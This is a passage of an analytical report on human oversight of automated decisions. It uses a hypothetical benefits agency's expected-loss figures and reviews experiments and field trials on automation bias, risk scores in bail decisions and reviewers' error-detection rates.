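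Severity and likelihood are the same in every row of the table, so a matrix would give all four arrangements the same rating. Their product, *pS*, is the most that a reviewer could save per case by catching every error, so a low product can rule review out. If only one stop in 500 were wrong, *pS* would be 10, and even a perfect reviewer would save less by preventing errors than the 20 units each review takes. A high product shows only that a good reviewer could save a lot, and the agency still has to find out whether its reviewers are good.

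In the last row, the supervisor reviews only the 1,000 cases that the system or another check has flagged as doubtful. These contain 60% of the errors, so the supervisor sees 120 wrongful stops and prevents 60 of them. The other 9,000 cases contain 80 errors, and reviewing them would cost more than it saved. Reviewing the flagged cases would still be better than having no review if the supervisor caught only 5% of the errors in them. If the supervisor and the caseworker are equally good at spotting errors, reviewing every case becomes cheaper than reviewing just the flagged ones only when they catch more than about two-thirds of the errors they see.

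The saving comes from choosing the right cases, not from replacing an approver with a supervisor. A caseworker who had to approve only the flagged stops would produce the same figures, and those claimants would also keep their money if the caseworker was away. If both catch half the errors, the flagged tenth must contain at least 46% of them for this arrangement to beat full review. An agency whose flags were little better than random would lose most of the benefit.

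The option with the lowest total loss also does not harm the fewest people. With a detection rate of 50%, the supervisor lets through 40 more wrongful stops than the caseworker who reviews everything. Full review is better if a wrongful stop causes harm worth more than about 6,730, not far above the assumed 5,000. People who disagree about the severity of losing a home will also disagree about *S*, so the formula does not make the choice objective. It does show which disagreements affect the choice. The agency can measure *d* by testing its staff.

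### How review fails

The detection rate depends on how an organisation sets up the review as well as on who does it. Chiodo and colleagues describe the different set-ups formally using oracle machines, an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (here, a person) and continue with the answer.

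Chiodo and colleagues count a question as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. They do not count an emergency stop as a result. This gives three types of set-up, each prone to different failures:

| Set-up | Real queries | Formal equivalent | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A total function, whose result depends only on the input unless the person halts it | Fatigue, automation bias, reluctance to halt the process |
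| Endpoint action | One, whose answer becomes the result | A many-one reduction | Confusing output, too little time, no later check on the person's judgement |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | A Turing reduction | Unclear roles, fatigue, many small answers that barely change the result |

At the benefits agency, a caseworker who can only accept or reject a finished proposal has to find the error without seeing how the system got there. If the system instead asked, while working, whether the claimant still held the job listed in its records, the caseworker might notice that the record was old. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for this reason. It would probably raise the detection rate in such cases, but each review would take longer, and a tired caseworker might start clicking through the questions.

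The formal categories don't measure that workload. In principle, a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one list of every possible combination of answers, which would make the set-up an endpoint action, but the list would have over a million entries. Chiodo and colleagues accept that people have limits that abstract oracles do not, and that it is hard to show whether a set of questions gives the person real influence. Classifying set-ups by type of query therefore can't replace testing how many errors people catch.

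The researchers group the causes of failure into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Only one category covers the person's own shortcomings. They started the list from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, then compared it with the existing literature. The list can help find weaknesses in a design, but it does not show how common each one is.

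All five played a part in a fatal crash in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car hit a pedestrian crossing the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when its software detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

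The operator had been looking down for about six seconds. An attentive operator might have seen the pedestrian without any warning, so the inattention mattered. But the job was to watch a car that hardly ever needed help, with hands hovering over the wheel, and the warning came too late to make up for a lapse. The operator's presence would have looked like a safeguard on a risk matrix, but its value in the expected-loss formula depends on the chance that someone in that position would act in time.

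### Ratings that already include the reviewer

If the benefits agency rated its system assuming that caseworkers catch 90% of errors, the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, or from 200 wrongful stops to 20. If it then removed the caseworkers because of the lower rating, all 200 wrongful stops would go through, ten times the number used in the rating.

If the 90% was a guess, keeping the caseworkers wouldn't make the rating right. If they actually caught only 10% of the errors, 180 claimants would wrongly lose their payments instead of 20. Canada's mitigation deduction allows a similar mistake.

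Rating residual risk is reasonable when deciding whether a system is safe enough to use with its safeguards in place. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people use matrices both to propose action on a hazard and to rate it again afterwards to show that a control has worked. The second rating is not evidence of this unless someone has measured the control's effect. In the expected-loss formula, *d* is a reviewer's effect on errors, and the agency should estimate it separately from *p* and *S*.

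Raters can also have different safeguards in mind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, first assuming that current practices continue and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations". The average severity of every risk was lower in the second scenario. For example, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years fell from about 22% to 12%. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Likewise, if an agency asks its staff to rate a system "with appropriate oversight", they may each imagine different oversight.

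### Errors that share a cause, and error rates nobody knows

A 2% error rate can describe two different systems. In one, each decision independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, so about 200 of the 10,000 stops are wrong. In the other, there is a 2% chance that a faulty data feed makes all 10,000 wrong, and otherwise there are no errors. Both systems have an expected loss of 1,000,000 without review and the same position on a matrix that rates individual decisions. But the second system usually causes no loss and occasionally causes a loss of 50 million. The real damage would probably be greater, because 10,000 people seeking emergency help at once would overwhelm the services that normally limit the harm.

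Matrices can't easily account for how risks combine. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, warns that users cannot add ratings together, so they can't treat any number of low risks as equal to a medium one. Saeri and colleagues caution against combining their 24 estimates into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

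However, a shared cause can make errors easier to catch. Suppose the data feed fails and a caseworker has a 10% chance of noticing the problem in any one file. If those chances are independent, the caseworker has a 99.5% chance of noticing it at least once in 50 files. A caseworker who could then halt the whole batch would protect almost everyone, but one who could only reject files one by one would protect only a few people. A caseworker who checked each proposal against the same faulty data would protect nobody, because the problem would be hidden in every file and the chances of noticing it would not be independent. For this kind of error, the power to stop the system and access to a separate source of information matter more than approving each decision.

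The agency may also not know its error rate. Suppose it thinks that 0.5% and 3.5% are equally likely, which still averages 2%, and that its caseworkers catch half the errors:

| True error rate | Loss with no review | Loss with full review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250,000 | 424,500 |
| 3.5% | 1,750,000 | 1,171,500 |

If the agency has to choose without knowing the true error rate, it should review everything, for an average loss of 798,000. If it could find out the rate first, it would skip the review at 0.5% and keep it at 3.5%, reducing the average loss to 710,750. The information is therefore worth up to 87,250. A thorough audit of 500 past decisions at 100 each would cost 50,000 and find two or three errors at the lower rate, compared with 17 or 18 at the higher one. A matrix might treat both rates as "unlikely" and give the agency no reason to run the audit.

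This works for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, but not for new or very rare harms, which have no past cases to count. Saeri and colleagues stress that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A precise expected loss calculated from such estimates would look more reliable than it is. It would be better to calculate the break-even detection rate for several plausible values of *p* and see whether the choice changes.

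### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

The argument so far has treated human review as a way to reduce losses. Many people would object that a human should decide whether someone loses their income, even if the human makes as many mistakes as the software. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that AI should support professional judgement in areas such as health care and criminal justice, because these areas involve accountability and human dignity, which algorithms may not fully capture.

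The dignity argument is strongest when the claimant gets a hearing. Someone can explain that they missed an appointment because their child was in hospital, and an official can understand why that matters and respond. The hearing has value even if the payment stops anyway. Because that value does not depend on the error rate, the argument supports rules like the GDPR's rather than a matrix that lets a more accurate system run without a human.

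In the hypothetical agency, a full review with a 10% detection rate costs 198,000 more than no review, or 19.80 per claimant. A legislature might well consider that a fair price for a human decision. But if the caseworker approves the stop without reading the file, the claimant gets no hearing and the spending does very little to protect their dignity.

Instead of paying 200,000 for 10,000 brief reviews, the agency could offer claimants who object a proper hearing before any payment stops. At 200 each, the same money would cover 1,000 hearings. People who are entitled to their benefits are probably more likely to object than those who know they are not, so the objections would also help the agency find errors. But some people are too ill or confused to object, or never open the letter, and the agency would have to contact them some other way or review their cases automatically.

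Legitimacy is a related reason. If the law gives an official the power to stop benefits, the public can reasonably expect that official to make the decision and explain it. Nominal approval doesn't meet this expectation, and may damage trust more than open automation if claimants later learn that nobody considered their cases. Legitimacy also depends on who authorised the system and whether the public had a say, and a caseworker at the end of the process can't settle either question.

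The argument from accountability is that somebody must answer for a wrong decision. But a caseworker's signature often identifies someone who could not have prevented the error. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the operator was held legally responsible after the Uber crash and the company was not, despite allegations of flawed technology and a poor safety culture. Kandikatla and Radeljić also warn that adding people to the decision process does not resolve accountability and may create new gaps in it. Accountability seems a better argument for giving people overall authority over the system (human-in-command) than for having them approve each decision. A manager who chose the software, set the workload and could have switched the system off is more responsible for an error than a caseworker who had two minutes per file.

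Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. When a person gives only a single approval at the end, their contribution is clear, but the computation before it remains opaque. Many questions and answers along the way give a better record of what went into the decision, but make it harder to tell which answer or step of the computation caused a mistake.

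That is a problem if the aim is to divide the blame between the caseworker and the software, but less of a problem if the law makes the agency liable either way. Chiodo and colleagues themselves point to British asbestos cases in which workers had developed a deadly cancer after exposure at several employers, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused it. The courts made employers pay in proportion to the exposure they were responsible for. A similar rule for AI could let claimants who wrongly lost their benefits receive compensation without anyone proving whether the caseworker or the system made the decisive mistake.

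## Controlled experiments on people checking AI output

In the hypothetical benefits agency, reviewing every case was worthwhile only if caseworkers caught at least about 30% of wrongful stops. Experiments suggest that reviewers can catch a much larger share when they are better at the task than the system, but they tend to lower the system's accuracy when they are worse at it. Participants were also poor at telling when the system was wrong. This matters most when harm is severe but unlikely, because the system is then right nearly all the time.

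*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A caseworker who checks proposed stops has to detect errors, but many experiments measure only overall accuracy. Accuracy can rise without anyone catching more mistakes, for example because people follow a good system more often.

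### Vigilance and automation bias

Psychologists were studying how people watch for rare signals long before current AI existed. People become less likely to detect a signal as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, according to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical account of such tasks, distinguishes two reasons people miss signals. They may have low sensitivity, meaning little ability to tell a real signal from noise, or a strict criterion, meaning they want strong evidence before reporting anything. A caseworker with low sensitivity needs better information, but one with a strict criterion may already suspect that a stop is wrong and still let it through.

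*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews this research and defines two kinds of mistake that automated advice leads to. In an error of commission, someone follows incorrect advice. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem that the system did not flag. Requiring a caseworker to approve each proposed stop can prevent only errors of commission, because the caseworker never sees the claimants the system did not flag.

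Even trained people make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation.

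### Risk scores for defendants

Ben Green, who later criticised policies that require human oversight, ran experiments with Yiling Chen of Harvard University on how people use risk scores. For the first, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they recruited 554 people through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real US defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a score from a statistical model about as accurate as those that US courts use.

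| Who made the prediction | Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

A false positive here is a defendant who kept to the terms of release but whose predicted risk of violating them was above the 50% threshold. Seeing the score helped people, but they would have done better to copy it. Of those who saw it, 24% were more accurate than the score and 64% were less accurate.

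Participants could not tell how well they or the score were doing. More confident participants performed worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy on their 25 cases. They raised the predicted risk above the score in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this came from double-counting factors, such as prior convictions, that the score already included. A reviewer's changes can therefore add errors that affect some groups more than others.

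### When people improve on the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to MIT Sloan (2024), it appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

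| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same comparison, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The last row therefore comes close to comparing a human in the loop with a human out of the loop, and accuracy was higher with the human out of the loop. For tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a caseworker does when approving or rejecting a stop, the average effect of combining human and AI was −0.27 compared with the better of the human or the AI alone.

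Two of the tasks came from a single study that used the same interface and pool of participants for both, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their changes to the AI's answers introduced more errors than they removed. When people identified birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI made 27 errors in every 100 photographs and people's final answers contained 10, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. That is a detection rate of at least 63%, about twice what the benefits agency needed.

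Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. An agency could therefore learn a lot by testing its caseworkers without the system before deciding whether they should check its output. If the caseworkers are worse than the system at judging eligibility, having them approve its decisions will probably reduce overall accuracy.

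Lower accuracy isn't always a reason to remove human checkers, though. Accuracy counts a wrongful stop and a wrongful reversal as one mistake each, but in the agency's figures a wrongful stop was ten times as costly. The experiments' results also varied widely, and the factors the researchers examined explained only some of the variation, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular office.

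### Professionals with a discriminatory AI

People paid a few dollars for online tasks may not care much about defendants. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, instead recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

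The researchers randomised who received advice:

- 460 professionals decided alone.
- 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men and Germans.

Participants knew which AI they had. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed the AI's grade for each characteristic, so participants could see if an applicant lost marks for being a woman.

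The professionals followed the two AIs equally. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An organisation that monitored override rates would have seen very active reviewers. But many of the overrides followed the participants' own preferences, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The AI's small but consistent influence still changed who got the job.

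The payment scheme partly explains this. Following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did, so someone who corrected for discrimination could expect to earn less. This makes the experiment a hard but perhaps realistic test of oversight. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, professionals said they represented their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

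*BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which participants followed a race-biased AI much more closely, selecting the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they had chosen across groups at equal rates. Deference depends on the task and how the advice appears. The Joint Research Centre's participants could see when the AI marked an applicant down for gender, but one choice of a man over a woman proves little, because he may have been stronger in other ways. Discrimination in the final choices shows most clearly when someone compares results by group across many decisions, which a caseworker approving one stop at a time does not do.

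### Why reviewers miss errors

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues that the EDPS also drew on: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, fitting intentions, and self-control, which an exhausted reviewer may lack. Participants in the experiments on risk scores and hiring had the power to intervene because they could enter any answer, so their failures have to come from a lack of one or more of the other three.

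People's judgements tend to be pulled towards a starting value, an effect called anchoring. In Green and Chen's first experiment, the algorithm's score had an average influence of 0.61, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the score and 1 means adopting it. Suppose a caseworker who had read only the file would put the chance that a claimant is ineligible at 30%, but the system's figure is 90%. An influence of 0.61 would move the caseworker's estimate to about 67%, and the caseworker would probably approve stopping the benefit. When severe harm is rare, the few wrong scores cause harm by swaying reviewers who would otherwise have objected.

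A score may also change what people consider important in a decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, were concerned that risk scores could make people focus more on reducing risk at the expense of other values. A fraud score could similarly make a caseworker think more about overpayments and less about eviction.

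**Participants had no independent information.** The Joint Research Centre deliberately limited its models to facts that the professionals could also see. In the experiments on defendants, people saw all the score's inputs, plus race and gender. Participants could weigh the facts differently but could not discover that one was false. A caseworker who checks a proposal to stop a claimant's benefits against the same outdated record the system used has the same problem. Requiring the caseworker's approval therefore protects against this kind of severe, rare error only if the caseworker can also call the claimant or an employer.

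**Rare errors.** Deferring to an accurate system can be a sensible response to experience. Suppose a caseworker judging from the file is right 90% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the system. The agency's system proposes 10,000 stops:

| Share of stops that are wrong | Wrongful stops the caseworker disputes | Correct stops the caseworker disputes | Share of disputes that are justified |
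|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 18 of 20 | 998 of 9,980 | 2% |

A caseworker whose objections are wrong five times out of six will soon learn to stop objecting. Their accuracy will improve, but they will no longer catch any errors. With the costs assumed earlier (5,000 for a wrongful stop and 500 for a wrongful reversal), they should keep objecting at a 2% error rate, because each objection saves an average of 776 and loses 422. At 0.2%, it saves 89 and loses 491, so phoning the claimant would be better than reversing the decision. An agency that scores its caseworkers on accuracy would train them to accept severe but unlikely harms.

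**Effort and time.** *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The agency creates the same obstacle if reviewers must fill in a form to reject a stop but can approve one with a single click.

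Faas and colleagues gave 12 people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These were design workshops with a single time limit, so they don't show how many errors the time pressure caused. They suggest that when serious errors are rare, checking every case leaves people too little attention for each one, and that people would do better checking fewer, more doubtful cases.

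### Tests of remedies

Green and Chen ran a larger experiment later in 2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, to compare ways of presenting a score. It had 1,156 participants in a version about defendants and 732 in a version about loans, with 40 cases each. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the score each arrangement closed:

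| Arrangement | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| See the profile and the score together | 46% | 68% |
| Judge first, then see the score and judge again | 60% | 82% |
| See both, then learn the outcome after each case | 1% | 33% |

Filling in an answer in advance based on the score, or explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score, made no significant difference compared with just showing the score.

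**Judging first** was the best arrangement. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it influenced predictions about black defendants more than those about white defendants, and judging first cut this difference by about 80%. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But Green and Chen's participants still did worse than the score alone. Accuracy was higher in arrangements where people matched the score more often, and those who judged first still did not rely on it more when it was right, so judging first helped people use a good score without teaching them to find its mistakes.

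Canada's visa officers have a stronger version of this safeguard because they do not see the system's analysis. This design seems better for severe but rare harm. But it takes as much work as deciding every case from scratch, so the agency loses most of the time it hoped to save.

The evidence for **training** is weaker than its popularity suggests. The nearest thing to training in Green and Chen's experiment was telling participants the outcome of each case, and it made their predictions worse. The outcomes were all-or-nothing, and participants began making all-or-nothing predictions. When a defendant with a 30% risk turns up in court, the score can feel wrong, although one outcome doesn't disprove it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how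 the algorithm worked.

Benefit decisions may be easier to learn from, because investigators can often establish whether a claimant was entitled to the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, so an agency could start new caseworkers on cases the system got wrong.

**Explanations and confidence displays** made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation can therefore be judged by how easy it makes checking. "Income weighted heavily" gives a caseworker nothing to check, while a link to the payslip behind the figure lets them see in seconds that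 the payslip is a year old. Confidence figures have a further weakness for rare, severe harms, because a system working from a false record may report high confidence.

The evidence for using **planted errors** to keep people alert is mostly indirect. If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, adding known errors should keep them looking, but they may learn to recognise the planted errors and still miss real ones. Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring detection rates, provided there are enough of them. If caseworkers caught 8 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 61%, so the agency could not tell whether it had passed its 30% break-even point. If they caught 80 of 200, the range would narrow to 33% to 47%, which is entirely above that point.

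**Second reviewers** help if they make different mistakes from the first. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people and several AIs did best, because people and AIs make systematically different errors. Pooling diagnoses differs from having one doctor check another's conclusion. If two caseworkers each catch 20% of errors independently, together they catch 36%. If the second sees the first's approval and copies it, or both rely on the same outdated record, they still catch 20%.

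*Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging output from an AI they know is usually right, also concludes that giving them useful help is far from simple. There is no good evidence that any of these remedies produces high detection rates for rare errors.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Some of the failures may come from testing people who were unsuited to the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four studies without the bias used experts doing work that suited them, and the studies that did find bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence of it.

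Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The two results are compatible, because experts may defer less without being more accurate. The Joint Research Centre's professionals also often overrode the AI without removing its bias. Expertise probably helps with some tasks, but an agency shouldn't assume that its staff have the expertise a given task needs.

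Experiments also leave out things that could help a real reviewer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that experiments simplify the information available to judges, who may notice facts about a case that no algorithm records. A caseworker may know a claimant, and may spend an hour on a worrying file. Other omissions probably make laboratory results too optimistic. Participants know they are being studied and finish in one sitting, while a caseworker may see the same kind of proposal for years and have a target for closing cases.

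The largest gap is in how often the system is wrong. People who see an AI misidentify 27 birds in 100 are constantly reminded to check. A caseworker who reviews 50 proposals a day would meet about one error a day at a 2% error rate, but only one every two working weeks at 0.2%. High detection rates for common errors may not carry over to rare ones. Reviewers also cannot be relied on to notice any decline in their detection. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants' confidence stayed flat across tasks while their detection of defects varied substantially.

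### Comparing the three levels directly

No experiment appears to have compared a human in the loop, over the loop and out of the loop on the same task. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) comes closest. When participants had to delegate a decision completely, 66% preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human adviser. Keeping a person in the loop raised that share by seven percentage points but made the decisions less accurate. This should worry any agency that adds a reviewer mainly to reassure the public.

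There is even less evidence about supervision. Green and Chen's pre-filled answers somewhat resemble it, since the score's prediction stood unless the participant changed it. Participants were about as accurate this way as when they had to enter an answer themselves. But they still went through every case, whereas a supervisor with a queue of 500 proposed stops may look at only ten, and the other 490 will take effect. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the person is away, which is when an approver and a supervisor differ most.

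A direct test would randomly divide one set of proposals, including known errors, among caseworkers who must approve each stop, supervisors who can cancel stops during a notice period, and a system that runs alone. It would count wrongful stops and wrongful reversals and measure staff time over several months. At a 2% error rate, each group would need 5,000 proposals to include 100 errors. At 0.2%, each would need 50,000, which helps explain why there is so little evidence about severe but unlikely harm.

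## Field studies in courts, child protection and welfare offices

Officials know more about their cases than participants in an experiment do, and they work with the same system for years. Field studies suggest that this sometimes makes them better overseers. In one trial, child protection workers who could see a risk score made better decisions than those who could not, although they did not follow the score closely. In courts, scores have changed judges' decisions only modestly. Most judges in one US city did worse when they departed from an algorithm than if they had followed it.

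These studies examine whether officials change the system's results, whether the changes improve outcomes, and who gains or loses from them. The questions are separate because a caseworker could reject hundreds of proposals to stop benefits without helping claimants overall, or help most claimants while making things worse for one group.

In all the randomised trials described here, a person makes every decision, and the researchers vary only whether that person sees a score. The trials therefore measure what a score adds to human judgement, but the benefits agency needs to know what a caseworker adds to a system it already has. Researchers have had to estimate that indirectly.

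### How often officials depart from a score

In many US courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must deposit money, known as cash bail, to go free before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to inform this decision. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

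*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of such scores with a real judge, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police affidavit about the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge could ignore the recommendation.

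*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from the files alone, without a hearing. The table shows how often decisions differed from the recommendation, including in cases where the judge never saw it. The Dane County figures come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the first year's 1,891 cases.

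| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| **Total disagreement** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** | **57.7%** | **51.7%** |

The Dane County judge overrode a quarter of the recommendations when shown the scores and disagreed with 30% without seeing them, so showing the score reduced disagreement by only about six percentage points. The reduction in Utah was about the same size, although judges there disagreed twice as often and mostly in the opposite direction. An agency can therefore learn little about a system's influence from the override rate unless it also knows what its staff would have decided on their own.

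A risk tool's influence on judges can also fade. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than a million criminal cases there. According to the abstract in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), she found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases before trial. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson explained that judges were returning to their previous habits.

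Kentucky's judges deferred less over time, although laboratory work on automation bias suggests that officials check less and defer more as they get used to a system. Either pattern is a reason for an agency to repeat its measurements, because a test in the first months after launch may not show how staff behave five years later.

Judges also respond to pressures unrelated to whether a recommendation is right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in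 some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect more blame if a defendant released against advice commits a crime.

### Reading an override rate

Suppose four benefits offices each review 1,000 proposals to stop a claimant's payments. The figures are invented:

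| Office | Override rate | Wrong proposals | Errors caught | Correct proposals changed | Detection rate | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 2 |
| B | 1% | 100 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 92 |
| C | 20% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% | 40 |
| D | 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% | 320 |

Offices A and B have the same low override rate, but A has an accurate system and careful reviewers, while B's reviewers miss nearly all of the system's errors. Reviewers in C and D override a fifth of proposals, but C's reviewers remove most of the errors, while D's introduce more errors than they correct.

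D's detection rate equals its override rate, which is what random choice would produce on average. A reviewer who changed every fifth proposal without reading it would catch about a fifth of the errors. Reviewers are picking out errors only if their detection rate is higher than their override rate. By this test B's reviewers have some skill, since nearly all the proposals they change are wrong, but they change far too few.

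The agency cannot tell these offices apart by examining only the decisions that staff changed, because B's overrides would look excellent. It also has to investigate a random sample of the proposals that staff approved, since those include the errors staff missed.

### Whether judges' changes help

Mistakes are harder to identify in bail decisions than in benefit decisions, because nobody can observe what a defendant who got cash bail would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the random assignment. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases 60 of those 70 without bail when the score is hidden and 63 when it is shown, unnecessary cash bail falls from 10 cases to 7. The researchers don't know the figure of 70, but it should be about the same in two randomly assigned groups, so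 they can still calculate the drop of 3.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the score did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes. They also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had taken effect automatically, which is close to comparing a human in the loop with a human out of the loop. Because some outcomes are missing, they could give only a range for each difference. Automatic decisions would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, and it is unclear whether they would have missed fewer people who went on to offend or fail to appear.

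How the judge compares with the recommendation alone depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is relative to a mistaken release. The data favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then missed a court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. Below those ratios the result was unclear, and the data did not favour the recommendation alone at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an open-weight language model far weaker than current ones, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant that the PSA uses.

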